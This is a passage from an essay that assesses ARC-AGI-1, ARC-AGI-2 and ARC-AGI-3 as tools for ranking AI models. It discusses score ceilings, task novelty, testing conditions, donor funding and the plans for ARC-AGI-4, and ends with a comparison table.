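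The tasks also need to differ in difficulty, or a model that can solve one can solve them all. If scores cluster at both ends of the scale with few in between, that may mean the tasks don't differ enough. Of the 19 models with an ARC-AGI-3 score on the results list, eight are below 6%, six are above 96%, and five are in between. Some of this split comes from mixing scores from different harnesses, but it also fits the all-or-nothing pattern that the foundation saw in how models play.

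The games get harder from level to level, but the designers graded them by what people find hard. To rank models, a benchmark needs tasks that vary in how hard they are for models. ARC-AGI-2 separated models better, perhaps by luck. Its listed scores include at least one in every ten-point band from 0% to 100%.

### Tasks that are new to the solver

Once models have trained on enough similar tasks, a benchmark's ranking mostly reflects which models trained on more of them. A suspicious gap between a model's scores on public and hidden puzzles is one sign of this, though a model trained on lookalike puzzles may not show that gap.

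The ARC-AGI-3 developers tried to measure novelty by asking whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solvers combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The idea is sensible, but the threshold is lenient. If each solver has 400 lines, the pair would fail with a joint program of 400 lines or fewer but pass with one of 500, even though the second game added only 100 lines. If the 400-line solvers are already as short as possible, no joint program can be shorter than 400 lines, so the rule catches only pairs in which the second game adds nothing.

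The foundation also deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's hidden games different from the public ones, with many mechanics that the public games don't use. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for every private one. Training a model on imitations of the public games therefore helps less with the hidden ones. Any set eventually becomes familiar, so ARC Prize's testing policy relies on a new version roughly every year.

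### Fixed conditions and affordable repeats

Two scores belong in the same ranking only if the models were tested under the same conditions. The clearest sign of a problem is a model with two official scores and a results list that doesn't specify which one it shows. ARC-AGI-3 has this problem, but the grid puzzles mostly don't. The foundation does publish its testing code and replays of the games, so outsiders can usually find out how a model was tested.

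Repeating a test is the only way to find out how much a score varies from run to run. At the $1.90 per task reported for GPT-5.2, a run on all 120 grid puzzles costs $228, so ten runs would use less than a quarter of the foundation's $10,000 limit. ARC Prize's leaderboard page describes competition systems that use only $50 of computing for 120 tasks. The foundation doesn't repeat its runs. It says it needs to limit how often hidden tasks leave its servers, which is a real concern, but for a saturated version I would rather have the repeats.

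Nobody yet knows how much a score on the ARC-AGI-3 games varies by chance, because repeating runs costs too much. Five repeats of Astra's cheapest run would cost about $87,000. That cost may fall somewhat, since prices tend to drop and better players need fewer moves.

### An order that carries over to other work

People rank models to learn which is better at tasks outside the benchmark. Evidence for such a ranking would show that models that lead on the benchmark also lead on those tasks, even after accounting for the tendency of newer models to beat older ones at everything.

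In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argues that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. From 2019 to 2024, language models improved on most benchmarks as they grew, but their ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low. Then OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, began to succeed. The paper also connects later progress on ARC-AGI-2 with the success of coding agents.

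This is a good argument that the benchmark once detected something important, but it is weaker evidence about rankings. It describes a single event, which the benchmark's own makers picked out afterwards, and that event concerns the difference between two kinds of model, not between close competitors of the same kind.

ARC-AGI-3 has a less convincing record. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto called the result scandalous because the model was so good at mathematics and coding. Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, yet the two scored the same on one broad index. ARC-AGI-3 may measure something that the index leaves out, or it may measure little beyond skill at such games. Researchers could take a dozen models with similar index scores and very different ARC-AGI-3 scores, and check whether the higher scorers on ARC-AGI-3 do better at unfamiliar work, such as learning an unusual piece of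 software without a manual.

### Who pays for the test

Even an excellent test loses its value if the people who run it favour one company. This bias is hard to see in the scores, so readers have to look at the organisers' funding, rules and past decisions.

ARC Prize (2025) wrote in January 2025 that its founders had paid for everything so far. That November, it announced donations from five AI labs to develop ARC-AGI-3. The labs were presumably Ndea, xAI, Google, Prime Intellect and Nous, which its home page named among its supporters. As of August 2026, the reported contributions included $2 million from Ndea and $1 million from xAI, according to AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation*, a conference directory entry. ARC Prize's March 2026 donation page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, lists $100,000 from Google.

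Ndea is the AI lab where Chollet and Knoop work, so the largest reported gift comes from the founders' own company. Ndea has no model on the results list, but xAI and Google do. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears on the donation page.

The foundation's policy has several safeguards:

- It discloses all donors.
- Sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no say in what the foundation tests or when it publishes.
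- Board members and staff must disclose any interest in a lab whose models the foundation tests, such as shares or an advisory role, and stay out of decisions on testing it or publishing its results.
- An outside panel of academics reviews the methods.

These rules are better than those of many benchmarks, and the published scores show no obvious favouritism. Grok 4.7, from the donor xAI, is listed with a lower ARC-AGI-2 score than its predecessor. OpenAI, which isn't on the donation page, has the highest scores.

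The weak point is benchmark design. The policy promises that sponsors have no special influence over the development of benchmarks, but the donation page says under "Input" that some donors may join advisory groups, "contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria". Large donors may also be invited onto the board. A company that helps decide what the next test measures could gain an advantage without interfering with any individual score. The recusal rule doesn't cover the choice of tasks, because it applies only to decisions about testing a lab and publishing its results.

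The academic panel could watch over such decisions. The policy names Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra as members, and the 2025 announcement also named Guy Van den Broeck. Mitchell's membership is encouraging because she co-wrote PotARCin, which casts doubt on what a correct grid shows. But the panel only gives a high-level review of the policy and approach. It doesn't check each result, and the foundation's board makes the decisions.

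The spending limit also raises a governance question. The foundation responded to Claude Opus 4.8's overspending by setting a hard limit for each game, but later let Astra's runs exceed its $10,000 cap. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as donated credits, which the policy allows. But the foundation should explain any exception to a published rule, especially one that lets one company's model keep playing.

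The policy on publishing scores has a smaller gap. The foundation must publish a score within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already out, but there is no deadline for a model that is never released. A company could in principle have several unreleased versions tested and release only the one that scored best.

Independence from AI companies is a problem for other benchmarks as well as ARC. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists OpenAI among its clients and partners for developing FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI cited alongside ARC-AGI-3 when it launched Astra. Epoch discloses this, as it should. Few organisations are both able to test leading models and unconnected to the companies that make them, so disclosure and outside checks may be the best readers will get.

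### Replacing a worn-out version

A new, harder version of a benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but they can't be compared directly with scores on the old version. In early 2025, a reader who saw o3-preview at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and then o3 at 3% on ARC-AGI-2 might have thought that models had got worse. To compare results across versions, testers need scores from the same models on both.

Models that score near 0% or 100% on either of two ARC-AGI versions help little in comparing the versions' scales. In the results list, 12 models score between 10% and 90%, the range Epoch AI uses for its index, on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Only three do so on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. Their ARC-AGI-3 scores may not come from the same harness. This is too little evidence to convert scores between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

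For the next version, the foundation could choose its linking models in advance. Models with downloadable weights are particularly suitable because anyone can rerun them years later, whereas a company can withdraw or alter a commercial model. A good set would include both weak and strong models, so that a few still score in the middle of the scale if the new test turns out harder or easier than planned. The foundation should also test new releases on both versions for some months.

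Old results need to stay available with their date and conditions, and charts should show a gap where the test changed. ARC-AGI-3's replays record every move, so when the foundation switched to a different human baseline, anyone with the replays and the new baselines could recompute the old scores without new runs. Changing the harness does require new runs, because a model with better memory would have made different moves.

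It also helps to decide in advance when to retire a version, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend writing that rule when designing the benchmark. They also recommend making tests large enough to detect the differences that matter, refreshing the tasks, and reporting the uncertainty next to each score. The foundation does refresh its tasks, but it replaces versions on a schedule, about once a year, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached the ceiling under one harness in less than half that time. A rule such as "start the replacement once the five best models are within 5 points of each other" would trigger a replacement sooner.

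### ARC-AGI-4 and the scoring of invention

Faisal reports that the foundation wants to launch the next version, ARC-AGI-4, in the first quarter of 2027, and that it is aimed at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. In September, ARC Prize wrote that it was looking into how to evaluate such innovation, along with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.

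Scoring inventions will be the hard part, because there is no accepted answer to compare them with, as there is for a grid puzzle, and no final level to reach, as there is in a game.

One way around this is to score the result and ignore how the solver got there. For example, an invented task might be to write a procedure that sorts any row of coloured cells, using a few unusual moves, in as few steps as possible. A program can count the steps without a judge, and scores could keep improving until someone finds an optimal procedure.

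But a solver can do well at this by trying a vast number of variations, much as the brute-force programs of 2020 did. Faisal writes that the foundation sees 2026 as the year leading AI showed it could exhaustively work through open problems once they are formalised. If current systems are good at this, a task with a precise measure of success suits them. The harder part of inventing may be noticing a problem and deciding what would count as a solution, and a solver doesn't have to do that when the task states its measure.

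Human judges could assess originality more directly, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. They also can't know whether an idea that is new to them was in the model's training data. The designers could avoid that last problem by inventing a small world with its own rules, as they did for the games, so that no task in it has a known solution.

The human baseline will also need some thought. Ordinary people can finish many of the ARC-AGI-3 games within 20 minutes, but whether they can invent something in that time depends on how modest the invention is. Tasks that only a few gifted people can complete would break the series' principle of being easy for humans, while tasks that almost everyone can complete may look more like ordinary problem-solving than invention.

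I think ARC-AGI-4 could probably rank models, since ranking only requires scoring their results. It is much less certain that a high score would show invention, and the designers will need evidence other than the score to establish that.

### The criteria applied to the three versions

The judgements below are for leading models at the end of 2026, except where the table mentions weaker ones.

| Criterion | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
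|---|---|---|---|
| Room at the top | None: ten models tie at 98.5% | Almost none: nine models within 5 points | None with the Provider Adapter, plenty on the Standard harness |
| Room at the bottom | Good: the weakest listed model scores 22.7% | Fair: one listed model is below 5% | Poor: eight of 19 models are below 6% |
| Enough tasks | 100, too few for close rivals | 120, too few for close rivals | 55 games, so only large leads count |
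| Graded difficulty | Good among weaker models | Good: a score in every ten-point band | Poor so far: most models are near one end |
| Novelty | Weak: published tasks since 2019 | Weak: developers can generate similar puzzles by the million | Better: most games are hidden and differ from the public ones |
| Fixed conditions | Good | Good | Mixed: two harnesses, and new scoring rules since launch |
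| Affordable repeats | Yes, but the foundation runs each test once | Yes, but the foundation runs each test once | No: over $17,000 per run for GPT-6 Astra |
| Order carries over | It detected the arrival of reasoning models | Unclear among the leaders | Unclear: large gains without gains on a broad index |
| Independence | Disclosed donors and recusal rules | The same | The same, but AI labs helped to pay for its development |
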